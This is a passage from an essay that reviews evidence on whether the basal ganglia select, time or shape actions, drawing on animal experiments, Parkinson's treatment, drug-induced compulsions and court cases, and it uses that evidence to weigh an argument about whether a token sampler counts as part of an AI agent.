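These experiments changed which lever the mice pressed, as expected if the basal ganglia choose actions. On long trials, though, slow movement could also explain the errors. The mice went left first, so one that was slow to cross the box would still be near the left lever after eight seconds and might press it. Mice that had lost the direct pathway did tend to stay on the left. Slowness is a poor explanation for the errors on short trials, when the lever the mouse approached first was also the correct one. A faulty sense of time might explain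 those errors, since the task depends on judging how long the levers have been away.

### Monkeys that guess before all the evidence is in

Experimenters can separate choosing from moving by having an animal keep its hand still while it decides. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to hold a handle in a central circle while 15 tokens jumped, one every 200 milliseconds, each to one of two targets on opposite sides. The monkey guessed which target would end up with more tokens by moving the handle to it, and earned a drink if it was right. It could guess at any time. After a guess, the remaining tokens jumped faster, every 150 milliseconds in "slow" blocks of trials and every 50 in "fast" ones. An early guess therefore saved time but was more likely to be wrong.

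The task lets researchers calculate how good the evidence is after every jump. If *N*_L tokens are already in the left target and *N*_C are still in the centre, the probability that the right target will win is

P(right) = (1 / 2^N_C) · Σ_k N_C! / (k! (N_C − k)!)

where *k*, the number of further tokens that go left, runs from 0 to 7 − *N*_L or to *N*_C, whichever is smaller. The sum counts the ways in which the left target can finish with no more than seven tokens. If the right target leads by four tokens to one, its chance of winning is 83%. If it leads by seven to four, the lead is still three, but the chance is 94% because only four tokens are left.

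Earlier work suggested that people and monkeys solve this task by multiplying the evidence by an urgency signal, which grows over time and favours neither target, and choosing a target when the product reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, evidence of 0.3 is too weak while urgency is 1 but is enough once urgency reaches 2.

Thura and colleagues recorded 629 neurons in three areas of cortex and 107 in the globus pallidus, whose internal segment is a main output of the basal ganglia. In a statistical analysis, four patterns accounted for about 80% of the variation in firing. One followed the evidence until the monkey committed to a choice, and then followed the chosen side. Two followed urgency, and the fourth marked the change from deliberating to acting.

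Premotor and motor cortex showed all four patterns, and prefrontal cortex mainly followed the evidence. Activity in the globus pallidus followed urgency while the monkey deliberated and had no clear relation to the evidence until the monkey decided. Thura and Cisek drew a similar conclusion from pallidal recordings in 2017, suggesting that the region helps the animal commit to a choice but does not determine what it chooses.

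If the basal ganglia chose the target, their output should follow the tokens, as cortical activity did. The result also counts against Bogacz and Gurney's model, at least for this task, because in that model the output for each action follows the probability that the action is correct. Thura and colleagues recorded far fewer neurons in the globus pallidus than in the cortex, but found much the same pattern when they used equal numbers from each area.

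The findings in mice may differ less from those in monkeys than they seem to. Li and Jin's mice acted on each preference by walking towards a lever, whereas the monkeys kept their hand in the centre until they had decided. Perhaps basal ganglia output comes to favour one action only when the animal commits to it. If so, a mouse that commits to the left lever and later to the right one would show the kind of shift Li and Jin recorded.

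### What survives when the basal ganglia are silent

A more direct test is to silence the output of the basal ganglia. In *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010), Desmurget and Turner did this by injecting a drug into the motor part of the internal globus pallidus in two monkeys. The monkeys had practised a series of four reaches until they could anticipate each target, and they also made reaches in random order. The drug made individual reaches slower and less accurate, about equally in both conditions. But the monkeys still performed the practised series fluently, and still tended to slip into it when the order was random.

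This result is more consistent with the basal ganglia adjusting the vigour and details of movements than with their choosing actions. However, the monkeys had little to choose, because visible targets guided their reaches. The injection also spared the parts of the globus pallidus that deal with goals and rules, where one might expect more general choices to be made.

Experiments on rats suggest that the basal ganglia are very important for the details of learned movements. In *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills* (2021), Dhawale and colleagues recorded and manipulated basal ganglia activity in rats that had learned complex movements for a task. They found that the motor part of the circuit was crucial for producing the learned movements. Kiah Hardcastle, who works in the same field at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a rat may repeat a movement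 30,000 times, but after damage to this part of the striatum "they never do that movement again".

Neuroscience News' *Dancing Rats Show How the Brain Learns* describes an experiment in which Wolff and colleagues disrupted the connection from the thalamus to the basal ganglia in rats that had each developed their own elaborate "dance" for pressing a lever. Afterwards, the rats still pressed the lever, but they went back to swatting at it, as they had when they first learned the task.

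Whether this is evidence against the basal ganglia choosing actions depends on the definition of an action. If the action is pressing the lever, the rats could still choose it and had lost only the details of how they pressed it. If the dance and the swat are different actions, the rats could no longer select the dance.

Hardcastle and colleagues also found that basal ganglia activity tracks movements that don't depend on the basal ganglia. The striatum seems to use one code for learned movements and another for natural ones. According to Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*, the researchers concluded that the basal ganglia alternate between "being an essential actor and a mere observer". Without a supporting intervention, recordings that match an animal's behaviour, including those from Li and Jin's mice, are therefore fairly weak evidence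 that the basal ganglia control that behaviour.

### Fast decisions and fast movements in people

Timing and vigour are easy to confuse, because both affect how soon a person finishes responding. Herz, Bange and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, separated them in 13 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for treatment. Each person watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed a force sensor with the left or right hand to report its direction. They were told to be either fast or accurate. The sensor measured when the press began (reaction time) and how long it took to reach full force (movement time).

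A rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second in the subthalamic nucleus weakened after the dots appeared. When it weakened more, people responded sooner and seemed to need less evidence, but they didn't move faster. When the rhythm was weaker during the press, people moved faster, but only if they had been told to be fast. The rhythm's strength during the press was unrelated to reaction time.

Herz and colleagues then stimulated the nucleus in short bursts in ten patients. Stimulation just before the dots appeared made patients worse at adjusting their reaction times to the instruction, without noticeably changing how often they were right. Stimulation about 330 to 460 milliseconds after the dots appeared made them worse at adjusting their movement times. This is good evidence that the basal ganglia affect both timing and vigour, although the group was small and all of them had a basal ganglia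 disease.

Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that a single urgency signal controls how fast people decide and how fast they move. Herz and colleagues found that people tended to move faster after taking longer to decide, which fits this idea if urgency keeps growing until they act. But the change in rhythm after the dots appeared was unrelated to the change during the press, and stimulation affected decisions and movements at different times. Urgency may have one source but act through two partly separate controls.

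Herz and colleagues also found that the subthalamic nucleus on each side of the brain helps set the decision threshold for its own side. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so a lower threshold on one side could presumably favour one of the two answers. If so, timing and choosing are not fully separate, because a part that affects how easily each option can be chosen has some influence over which one is chosen.

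### Weights instead of switches

In the original selector model, output neurons pause for the selected action and keep firing or fire faster for the others. In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) looked for this pattern in 17 mice that reached through a slit for a food pellet, grasped it, pulled it back and handled it. Of the 646 output neurons they recorded, 629 changed their firing during the task. About 72% of neurons fired less during at least one stage, and 88% fired more during at least one. Most responsive neurons did both, at different stages.

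The changes were closely tied to particular movements. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the neurons changed in the same way twice. When it stopped short of the pellet, some neurons that usually paused as the paw began to pull back did not. Falasconi and colleagues also manipulated the output while recording from its targets in the brainstem, and concluded that pauses in firing release movements and increases suppress them.

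This is evidence that the basal ganglia select fragments of a movement, such as reaching out or pulling back. It doesn't show that they choose between behaviors such as eating and running away.

*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. Mice reached for water, and overall activity in the same output nucleus rose during the reach. When Ruan and Yin silenced the nucleus with light for four seconds, the mice reached less often and more slowly, although one might expect removing inhibition to help. When they boosted its activity, the mice reached faster and were just as successful. Even a 12.5-millisecond pause in activity could abort a reach. A burst of the same length sped up the paw and altered its path but did not change the order of movements.

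The effects of silencing could still be consistent with a selector, because releasing every action at once might leave the mouse unable to carry out any of them properly. The effects of boosting are harder to reconcile with one, because extra inhibition should hold the paw back, but the paw sped up. Ruan and Yin argue that basal ganglia output continuously controls how a movement unfolds.

Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, offers a reason to expect such continuous control. By his estimate, roughly 200,000 striatal neurons in a mouse converge on about 12,000 neurons in this output nucleus, which in turn influence between 13 and 154 times as many neurons elsewhere. If each output neuron could only be on or off, it would convey a single bit at a time, which seems too little for everything the basal ganglia are supposed to do. Humphries suggests that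 an output neuron's firing rate instead acts as a weight on a fixed pattern of connections. He writes this as

D a = f

where **a** lists the firing rates of the output neurons, **D** gives the strengths of their connections, and **f** is the resulting inhibition of each target.

Suppose two output neurons inhibit three targets. The first target receives inhibition only from neuron A, the last only from neuron B, and the middle one receives half from each. If both neurons fire at 30 spikes a second, every target receives 30 units of inhibition. If A falls silent and B rises to 60, the targets receive 0, 30 and 60. This change releases the first target, leaves the middle one as it was and suppresses the last. Increases in firing matter as much as pauses here, and intermediate rates matter too.

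Humphries's theory is about how basal ganglia output works, and it is compatible with all four roles. On his account, the basal ganglia normally control their targets through partial settings, whereas in the robot that Prescott and colleagues built, partly open gates were a fault that made the robot slow or clumsy.

O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, prefer a view called late selection. They suggest that the striatum sends signals for and against many actions in parallel, and that circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord combine these signals and determine what the body does. Suppose reaching gets nine signals for and four against, while grooming gets five for and four against. Both have more support than opposition, so the circuits further down still have to select reaching over grooming.

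One reason for this view is that neurons in the direct and indirect pathways are often active together for the same action. Another is that the body uses many muscles at once, each to a different degree, so picking winners and losers would be a poor way to control them. O'Reilly and colleagues also doubt that the small number of output neurons forces the basal ganglia to pick a single winner. A rat has around 30,000 of these neurons on each side of the brain, far fewer than the 2.8 million neurons in the striatum but far more than the few hundred muscles they might have to influence.

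If this is right, the basal ganglia are not a selector in the strict sense, because they don't settle which proposal gets control. They would still make a large difference to the result. For instance, taking five votes away from reaching would let grooming win.

### A competition spread across the cortex

Late selection places the final choice downstream of the basal ganglia. Paul Cisek, one of the researchers behind the tokens task, thinks this choice happens mostly in the cortex, among the same neurons that control the movement. In Thura and colleagues' account, groups of neurons in premotor and motor cortex represent different reaches and compete with one another. Information from the prefrontal cortex favours one group or another, and urgency from the basal ganglia gradually intensifies the competition until a small advantage grows into a complete win.

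This resembles the mutual inhibition that Redgrave and colleagues contrasted with a central switch. It also predicts no sharp division between neurons involved in deciding and neurons involved in moving. Thura and colleagues looked for such a division in premotor and motor cortex and found a continuous range instead. Their analysis did find separate groups in artificial data that contained them, so the method seems able to detect such groups.

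In this account, the basal ganglia supply urgency and also help to complete the choice. As one group of cortical neurons becomes more active than its competitors, it begins to bias activity in the striatum and globus pallidus, which feed that bias back to the cortex. In the recordings, activity in premotor cortex moved towards commitment faster as activity in the internal globus pallidus became biased towards one side. This is only a correlation, since the researchers recorded most of the neurons at different times.

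Defenders of a central selector can reply that stimulating the basal ganglia changes what animals choose, which is hard to explain if they only set urgency or vigour. Yet silencing the internal globus pallidus mainly slows movement. *A computational model of cortico-basal ganglia circuits for deciding between reaching actions* (Mirzazadeh, 2025) calls the role of the basal ganglia "a matter of vigorous debate" and tries to reconcile the two findings. In the model, the decision emerges from a loop through the cortex and basal ganglia. Driving any part of the loop towards one option can bias the choice, but the rest of the loop can often still decide when one part is silenced. The model reproduces the limited effect of silencing when the evidence is strong, so decisions with weak evidence would be a better test of their role, since the cortex would have more trouble making those decisions alone.

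The hierarchy that Redgrave and colleagues proposed offers another reply. In it, copies of one circuit select aims, then actions, then patterns of muscle activity. Silencing a part that selects muscle patterns would distort a movement without affecting its aim, much as Desmurget and Turner found. *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* presents a computer model that also combines choosing and adjusting. The cortex generates the activity that shapes a movement, and the basal ganglia influence the movement by selecting among patterns of that activity.

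If every adjustment to a movement counts as a selection at some lower level, no experiment on movement could show that the basal ganglia don't select. A defender of this reply would need to say in advance which alternatives are competing and what would count as selecting the wrong one. Falasconi and colleagues come fairly close to doing this for reaching and pulling back, since those movements need different output and a paw can't do both at once. It is less clear what the competing alternatives would be when a burst of output makes a reach slightly faster.

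Researchers have not settled on one role for the basal ganglia. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* lists action selection and habit formation alongside the control of timing, vigour, amplitude and speed. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 make it look unlikely that the basal ganglia act as a simple on-off switch, and are strong evidence that they affect movements already under way. The basal ganglia probably also influence which action is selected, but there is much less evidence that they make the choice by themselves.

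### What each role would leave of the precedent

If the basal ganglia choose actions, line 1 is true as it stands, and the argument can move on to why they count as part of the animal. It would not matter much that their output is graded, as long as it determines which proposal gets control.

If the basal ganglia time the commitment to an action, they help determine when a choice made elsewhere takes effect. That would be a better precedent for a rule that sets when an AI agent stops deliberating than for code that picks among options. Timing and choosing could still overlap. If each hand had its own threshold for moving, for example, the thresholds would also help determine which hand moved.

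If the basal ganglia only set the vigour of actions, lines 1 and 3 are false. The basal ganglia would still be part of the animal, but not because they select actions. Showing that a token sampler selects would then be no evidence that it resembles them.

The same is true if the basal ganglia only shape the details of an action, unless those details are themselves small actions. A reach consists of several short movements, and a circuit that releases them one after another is selecting at that scale. This might even fit the token sampler, which also picks one small piece at a time. But the precedent would then be about assembling an action, and extending it to choosing what to do would require a further argument.

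If selection happens after the basal ganglia, in the midbrain or spinal cord, then the circuits there would be the sampler's counterpart, and the basal ganglia would resemble something that adjusts the scores before the sampler picks a token. Those circuits are just as clearly part of the animal, so a defender could base the argument on them instead. That would be harder if, as Cisek proposes, a choice emerges from a loop through the cortex and basal ganglia. The brain would then have no separate selector to compare with the sampler, and the precedent would apply at most to the loop as a whole.

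## Why the basal ganglia count as part of the agent

The basal ganglia are part of the animal whichever of these roles they have, so line 2 of the argument holds in every case. This raises a problem for line 3, which says they are part of the agent because they select. If they would be part of the agent even without selecting, selection is not the only reason they count, and it may not be a reason at all.

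### Six grounds of inclusion

At least six grounds of inclusion, or reasons for counting a component as part of an agent, could apply to the basal ganglia. A ground is sufficient if everything it applies to is part of the agent, and necessary if it applies to every part of the agent, so a single counterexample can show that a ground is not sufficient or not necessary.

| Ground | Has it, but seems to lie outside the agent | Lacks it, but is part of the agent |
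|---|---|---|
| Living tissue of the same organism | No clear case | Perhaps an implant |
| Two-way connection | A dance partner | The retina |
| Learning from the agent's successes and failures | A music app that learns a listener's taste | A newborn's grasp reflex |
| Sensitivity to the agent's needs and goals | A nurse | The retina |
| Loss of agency when it fails | The air supply | A finger |
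| Selection | A traffic light | The retina |

Of these grounds, being living tissue has the strongest claim to be sufficient, since it makes something part of the organism more or less by definition. Whether it is also necessary depends on whether implants count as part of the organism. But this ground applies equally to the kidneys and has nothing to do with deciding. Software isn't living tissue, so extending the precedent to it requires one of the other grounds, or some combination of them, to be sufficient.

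### Coins, referees and traffic lights

Two friends who can't agree on a restaurant toss a coin. The coin settles where they eat, but it isn't part of either friend. A defender of line 3 can reply that the rule covers only things that select as the basal ganglia do, whereas the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on how much anyone wants each meal. Suppose the friends instead use a spinner, with 70% of the dial for Thai food and 30% for Italian to match how strongly they feel. The spinner does respond to support for each option, but it still seems to be something the friends use.

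A football referee also weighs evidence. When two players claim the same throw-in, the referee compares their claims and awards the ball to one side. The defender can reply that the players are separate agents, so the referee isn't selecting among one agent's candidate actions. But a parent can do exactly that. Suppose a child wants to go swimming and to visit a friend on the same afternoon, and a parent who knows how much the child wants each permits one of them. The parent selects among the child's own proposals by lifting a ban, but is a different person from the child.

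A traffic light with sensors in the road comes close to what Redgrave and colleagues expect of a good selector. Cars on two roads compete for one junction. The controller compares the roads in a common currency, the number of cars waiting. It gives one road a clear green and the other a clear red, and holds each green for a minimum time so the signals don't keep switching back and forth. If every waiting car belonged to the same delivery company, the light would be selecting among that company's movements, but it would still belong to the city.

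The defender could narrow the rule further to cover only selectors that are permanently connected to the agent, or that have no goals of their own, which would exclude the parent. These restrictions are reasonable, but each adds a requirement besides selection, so selection would be at most part of the reason for counting something as part of an agent.

### Parts that select nothing

The retina turns light into nerve signals and does some processing (neighbouring cells inhibit one another, which sharpens edges), but it doesn't select between actions such as eating and running. The retina and the reflex arc are both plainly part of the animal, so a component doesn't have to select actions to count as part of it.

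This doesn't refute line 3 by itself, because different parts may belong to the agent for different reasons. But whatever makes the retina a part presumably applies to the basal ganglia too, so they would count as a part even if they didn't select actions. To test whether selection is enough to make something part of the agent, we have to look at selectors that are not the animal's own tissue. The spinner, the parent and the traffic light are selectors of this kind, and all three seem to lie outside the agent.

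### Loops, learning and needs

Unlike a traffic light, the basal ganglia form loops with the cortex. Hwang (2013), in *The basal ganglia, the ideal machinery for the cost-benefit analysis*, proposes that in these loops the direct pathway computes the expected benefit of a plan, such as the taste of a meal, and the indirect pathway computes its expected cost, such as the walk to the restaurant. In this model, the output depends on the difference between the two. A restaurant with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 5 has a net value of 3, while one with a benefit of 6 and a cost of 4 has a net value of 2. Each pass through the loop strengthens the better plan a little more, until the other one dies out.

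This model is a hypothesis, and when Hwang proposed it, nobody had shown that the two pathways divide benefits and costs between them. But in most accounts, the basal ganglia have two-way connections with the cortex, receive inputs that reflect the animal's needs, and are adjusted by dopamine according to how the animal's actions turn out.

The dance partner, the nurse and the music app suggest that none of these features is sufficient alone. Two-way connection and sensitivity to needs aren't necessary either, since the retina gets few signals back from the brain and works much the same in a hungry animal as in a full one. Together, though, the features give a reason unrelated to tissue for calling a selection the animal's own. The animal's own hunger and history affect what the basal ganglia select, and what happens next changes how they select in future.

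Even this combination is too broad, because it also fits the parent, who talks with the child, knows when the child is tired and learns from experience which outings go well. If the parent is still an outsider, that is probably because parents have their own goals and can act on them against the child's wishes. The basal ganglia have no goals apart from the animal's.

### Patients who act only when prompted

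Damage to the basal ganglia can take away a person's ability to start actions, which suggests another reason to count them as part of the agent. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes then damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. He lost almost all interest in his work, his garden and food, though his memory and general intellect were intact. "I have no go," he said. In seven years of appointments he never began the conversation. He sat motionless until the neurologist asked a question, then answered it briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He didn't seem sad, anxious or bored, so depression is an unlikely explanation.

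The neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues in Paris had already described similar patients, one injured by a wasp sting and another by carbon monoxide. They suggested the patients had lost a system for "auto-activation", which starts actions and thoughts from within. In Marseille, Ali-Chérif and colleagues reported on a 19-year-old woman with the same condition after carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in a village square one morning to rest, and after sunset they found her in the same place. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she didn't move as the shade shifted. Patients like her could carry out actions correctly when given a strong enough prompt.

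A later series by Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with damage on both sides of the brain, mainly to the globus pallidus. They too had lost their drive but kept their intellect, and some developed elaborate compulsions. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, long-term studies found that the ability to start actions does not recover significantly.

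It is less clear that these patients have lost the ability to select. The professor could pick a suitable answer to a question from many possible ones. But he did very badly on a card-sorting test and had not found the first rule after 50 trials. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* credits Levy and Dubois with one explanation, which is that the damaged basal ganglia no longer amplify the signal that helps to select a thought or behaviour. A weak internal signal would then have no effect, while the signal from a direct question might be strong enough without amplification. On this account, the patients still have some kind of selector, but their own wishes can no longer activate it.

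An experiment in *Disconnecting force from money* supports the same conclusion. It compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit after damage to the striatum and globus pallidus with 13 unmedicated patients who had Parkinson's disease. In one task, they squeezed a handle as hard as they were instructed to. In the other, the harder they squeezed, the more money they could win. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed instructions about as well as the other group, and their skin's electrical response to the money was similar, which suggests that they cared about it. But they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones.

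The damage seems to have cut the link between what these patients valued and what they did. They could still produce different forces on request, so the result supports including the basal ganglia in the agent for their sensitivity to needs and goals more than for selection alone. A defender of line 3 might answer that values enter a selector through salience, so a selector without that link is broken. The experiment can't rule this out. It also had only 13 people in each group, so finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that the patients' ability to follow instructions and their skin responses were unaffected.

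### When damage does not remove agency

Loss of agency is poor evidence of which parts belong to an agent, because many kinds of failure cause it. Damage to the thalamus can also produce auto-activation deficit, according to *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome*. Brain scans of seven patients in the series by Laplane and colleagues showed unusually low activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the visible damage was mostly elsewhere. Agency may depend on the loop connecting the basal ganglia, thalamus and prefrontal cortex, and breaking that loop anywhere could have much the same effect.

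Damage to the basal ganglia does not always cause this kind of loss. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) analysed 240 published cases of damage to the caudate nucleus, putamen and globus pallidus. The most common movement disorder was dystonia, in which muscles contract and twist the body into abnormal postures. It affected 36% of patients, and only 6% had symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so these figures may not be typical, but they suggest the effects of damage vary widely.

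Other parts of the brain can also take over. In *Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation*, Johansson, Toni and colleagues (2023) scanned 353 patients with Parkinson's disease and 60 healthy people as they pressed a button to choose one of up to three lit circles. The patients were slower overall and had less activity in the basal ganglia. Yet having more options slowed them no more than it slowed healthy people, which is surprising if their main selector was failing.

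Activity in the cortex predicted how severe a patient's symptoms were, but activity in the basal ganglia did not. Patients whose premotor and parietal areas became more active when there were more options tended to move less slowly and to do better on cognitive tests. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the cortex compensates for the damaged basal ganglia, and that patients get worse as this compensation fails. The result is a correlation, so patients with milder disease may simply have a healthier cortex.

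If Johansson and colleagues are right, the cortex of a mildly affected patient does some of the selecting that the basal ganglia used to do. The basal ganglia are still just as much a part of that patient, although a strict reading of line 3 implies that they are less so, at least to the extent that they have stopped selecting.

### Compulsive gambling on dopamine drugs

Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, are a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. Some patients on them develop compulsions. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes "Ms. A", a conscientious woman with no history of significant gambling who began taking the agonist pramipexole in her fifties. Within about six months, her trips to the casino became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years, as her dose rose, she lost a million dollars, took money from the family business and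 gained 40 pounds from uncontrolled eating. She knew that what she was doing was wrong and harmful but could not stop, and felt as if someone had programmed her to gamble. The urge disappeared within 10 to 14 days after she stopped the drug. When she briefly tried another agonist, similar behaviour returned.

The largest survey of this problem is the DOMINION study, in which interviewers questioned 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada. They found at least one impulse control disorder in 13.6% of patients:

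| Disorder | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

The rate of impulse control disorders was 17.1% among patients on a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the others. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study, though any bias from this would probably be against finding harm. A bigger problem is that doctors are more likely to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway. Surveys also miss cases that patients hide, and a single survey finds only current problems. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a study that followed patients on agonists and found that more than half had periods of impaired impulse control within five years.

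Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are a cause. Two studies found no difference in these symptoms between healthy people and patients who had not yet started treatment, and the behaviour often stops when patients stop taking the drug, as Ms. A's did. The drugs also seem to change how patients learn. Untreated patients learn normally from punishment and poorly from reward. Agonists reverse this, and a gambler who learns more from wins than from losses is likely to keep betting.

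In terms of the selector models, the drug probably raised the salience of gambling for Ms. A. Her basal ganglia may have kept selecting whichever action had the most support. If so, they were still working as a selector, and still part of her, even as they let through actions that she rejected.

### Hasty choices and tics

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, often in the subthalamic nucleus. A generator under the skin sends them more than 100 electrical pulses a second. In the selector models, this nucleus briefly holds back all actions, which gives a person time to think when two options are close.

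In *Hold your horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) tested this idea with choices between symbols that differed in how often they brought a reward. When the chances of reward were similar, such as 80% and 70%, healthy people slowed down, as did patients on or off medication and patients with their stimulators off. Patients with their stimulators on chose faster when the chances were similar than when they were far apart. Medication had no effect on this haste but made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes, so stimulation and medication seem to cause impulsiveness in different ways.

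The patients hurried, but their overall share of poor choices was the same with stimulation as without, as *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* points out. Attempts to repeat the finding about conflict have had mixed results. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reviews four studies with a total of 65 patients. Two found that stimulation made people more impulsive when options conflicted, and two did not. The effect also seems to depend on the task. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018) found that in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward, stimulation did not change how the amount of evidence people required fell as a decision went on.

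*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews another moving-dots experiment with short bursts of stimulation. A burst stopped patients from slowing down on difficult trials only if it came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. This adds to the evidence that the subthalamic nucleus helps to time choices.

Compulsions such as gambling mostly improve after surgery to implant a stimulator, probably because patients then need less dopamine medication. Herz and colleagues explain that acting hastily is different from being drawn to risk. A patient with a stimulator may get up from a chair too quickly despite poor balance, without being any more drawn to gambling.

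Tics are harder to classify. People with Tourette syndrome make sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat-clearing, and many researchers suspect that loops through the basal ganglia release them at the wrong time. Many people feel an urge before a tic and can hold it back for a while, and some say they give in on purpose to relieve the urge. Other tics take them by surprise. A blink might therefore be something a person does on one occasion and something that happens to them on another.

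People's impressions of their own choices may not settle whether the basal ganglia count as part of the agent. According to *Physiology of basal ganglia disorders*, it is an open question whether the will starts a voluntary movement or is a conscious perception that the brain produces while making one. If the will is a perception, the feeling of having chosen a blink is some evidence about how the person relates to the blink, but not about which part of the brain selected it.

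### Who owns the resulting acts

Patients differ on whether they blame the drugs or themselves. Ms. A felt programmed. Another woman on a dopamine agonist, described in *True vignettes*, found her new fascination with vacuum cleaners bizarre, though she kept looking at them in shops. By contrast, the BBC's *'My husband stole £600k for sex and antiques'* describes a man named Andrew who, according to his daughter, "never forgave himself", although his family blames a dopamine agonist for his thefts.

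A patient's view can also change. Carter and Hall, in *Parkinson's medication blamed for sexual offences*, describe a man who developed a strong sexual interest that distressed his wife. At first he said that he had always had these desires and that the drug had freed him to act on them. After his medication changed, he lost interest, regretted what he had done and blamed the drug. Carter and Hall also cite interviews by Ilina Singh and colleagues with adolescents who took Ritalin for attention problems, and with their parents. The adolescents and parents often blamed bad behaviour on a missed pill, but tended to credit the child for success in sport. People's judgements about which acts are really their own therefore depend partly on whether they are proud of those acts.

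Philosophers have looked for a more stable test. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. For Frankfurt, such a person can meaningfully say that the force moving them to take the drug is not their own. Ms. A fits this description well. The man who endorsed his new desires and later rejected them is a harder case, because the drug may have altered his endorsement along with his desires. Carter and Hall ask about someone who had resisted a harmful desire until taking the drug. One could argue that the act is partly that person's own because the desire was, or equally that the restraint was also theirs and the drug took it away.

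Courts have had to decide such cases. Carter and Hall report that a former member of parliament in Tasmania pleaded guilty to a sexual offence against a child. The prosecution accepted expert evidence that pramipexole had made him compulsive, and the court suspended his ten-month sentence in full, partly because he had stopped taking the drug and was unlikely to reoffend. In Britain, a patient on dopamine medication had almost 8,000 images of child abuse on his computer. The court convicted him but imposed no punishment, although he had to sign the sex offenders register. One image dated from before his treatment, but the judge dismissed it as an aberration.

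The Supreme Court of Tasmania was less lenient with a defendant who had taken the same drug, under the brand name Sifrol, and then committed crimes of dishonesty to get money. The court accepted that the drug had helped to create his need for money, but found that this did not significantly reduce his moral culpability, because many people who are short of money do not turn to crime. It contrasted him with the former politician, whose offence it regarded as a direct result of the drug's effect on his self-control. By this reasoning, culpability depends on how directly the drug led to the act.

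Civil courts can also make drug companies pay damages. Good Morning America reports that in 2008 a court in Minneapolis awarded a patient, Gary Charbonneau, $8.2 million in a suit against the makers of the agonist Mirapex.

In both sexual offence cases, the courts convicted the men but reduced or withheld punishment. They treated the acts as the men's own when deciding guilt, but not fully when assigning blame. Nobody in any of these cases needed to claim that the patient's basal ganglia had stopped being part of him. Where the defence worked, it worked because a drug had acted on a part of him. So a selector can belong to a person even when the person, and sometimes a court, disowns what it selects. If line 5 of the argument is about ownership, showing that a component is part of an agent would not establish that its selections are the agent's own acts.

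### Whether an implanted stimulator becomes part of the person

A stimulator that changes how a patient decides is a useful test of line 3 because it works where the basal ganglia work but isn't living tissue.

One reason to count a deep brain stimulator as part of the person is how closely it fits into the brain. Unlike a tool that the patient picks up and uses, it works all day inside the circuit that helps to time decisions, and if a doctor switches it off, the patient's symptoms return. Newer "adaptive" stimulators also respond to the brain. They record a rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus, switching on when it gets too strong and off when it weakens. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an external process counts as part of a person's thinking if people would readily count it as such if it happened in the head. A stimulator's electrodes are already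 in the head, so someone who accepts this argument has little reason to exclude the stimulator for being made of metal.

The case against counting the stimulator as part of the patient is that it has no stake in the patient's life. A clinician sets it, and it doesn't learn from what goes well or badly for the patient. Even an adaptive device responds only to a brain rhythm, and would respond in the same way whether the patient was hungry, frightened or making a major decision. The patient's dependence on the device is weak evidence that it is part of the patient, because patients also depend on tablets that change how the basal ganglia work, and nobody counts those as part of the patient. It also isn't clear that a stimulator selects actions. Herz and colleagues note that researchers have compared the effect of stimulation to that of a lesion. If that comparison is right, the device interferes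 with a selector rather than acting as one.

The case against counting today's devices as part of the agent seems stronger. An adaptive stimulator is a better candidate than a continuous one because its connection is two-way. Faster decisions don't favor either kind, since both produce them.

A clearer test would be an implant that replaced a patient's damaged basal ganglia. Suppose engineers built two versions. One takes its saliences from the patient's hunger, fears and plans, and adjusts itself when an action turns out well or badly for the patient. The other gets its saliences by radio from a company that wants the patient to buy its products. Both sit in the same place, receive the same proposals from the cortex and release one of them by disinhibition. Many people would probably accept the first implant as part of the patient and see the second as the company's means of controlling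 the patient. Someone who thinks that only living tissue counts would reject both. On either view, selecting actions is not enough to make an implant part of the patient, because both implants do it.

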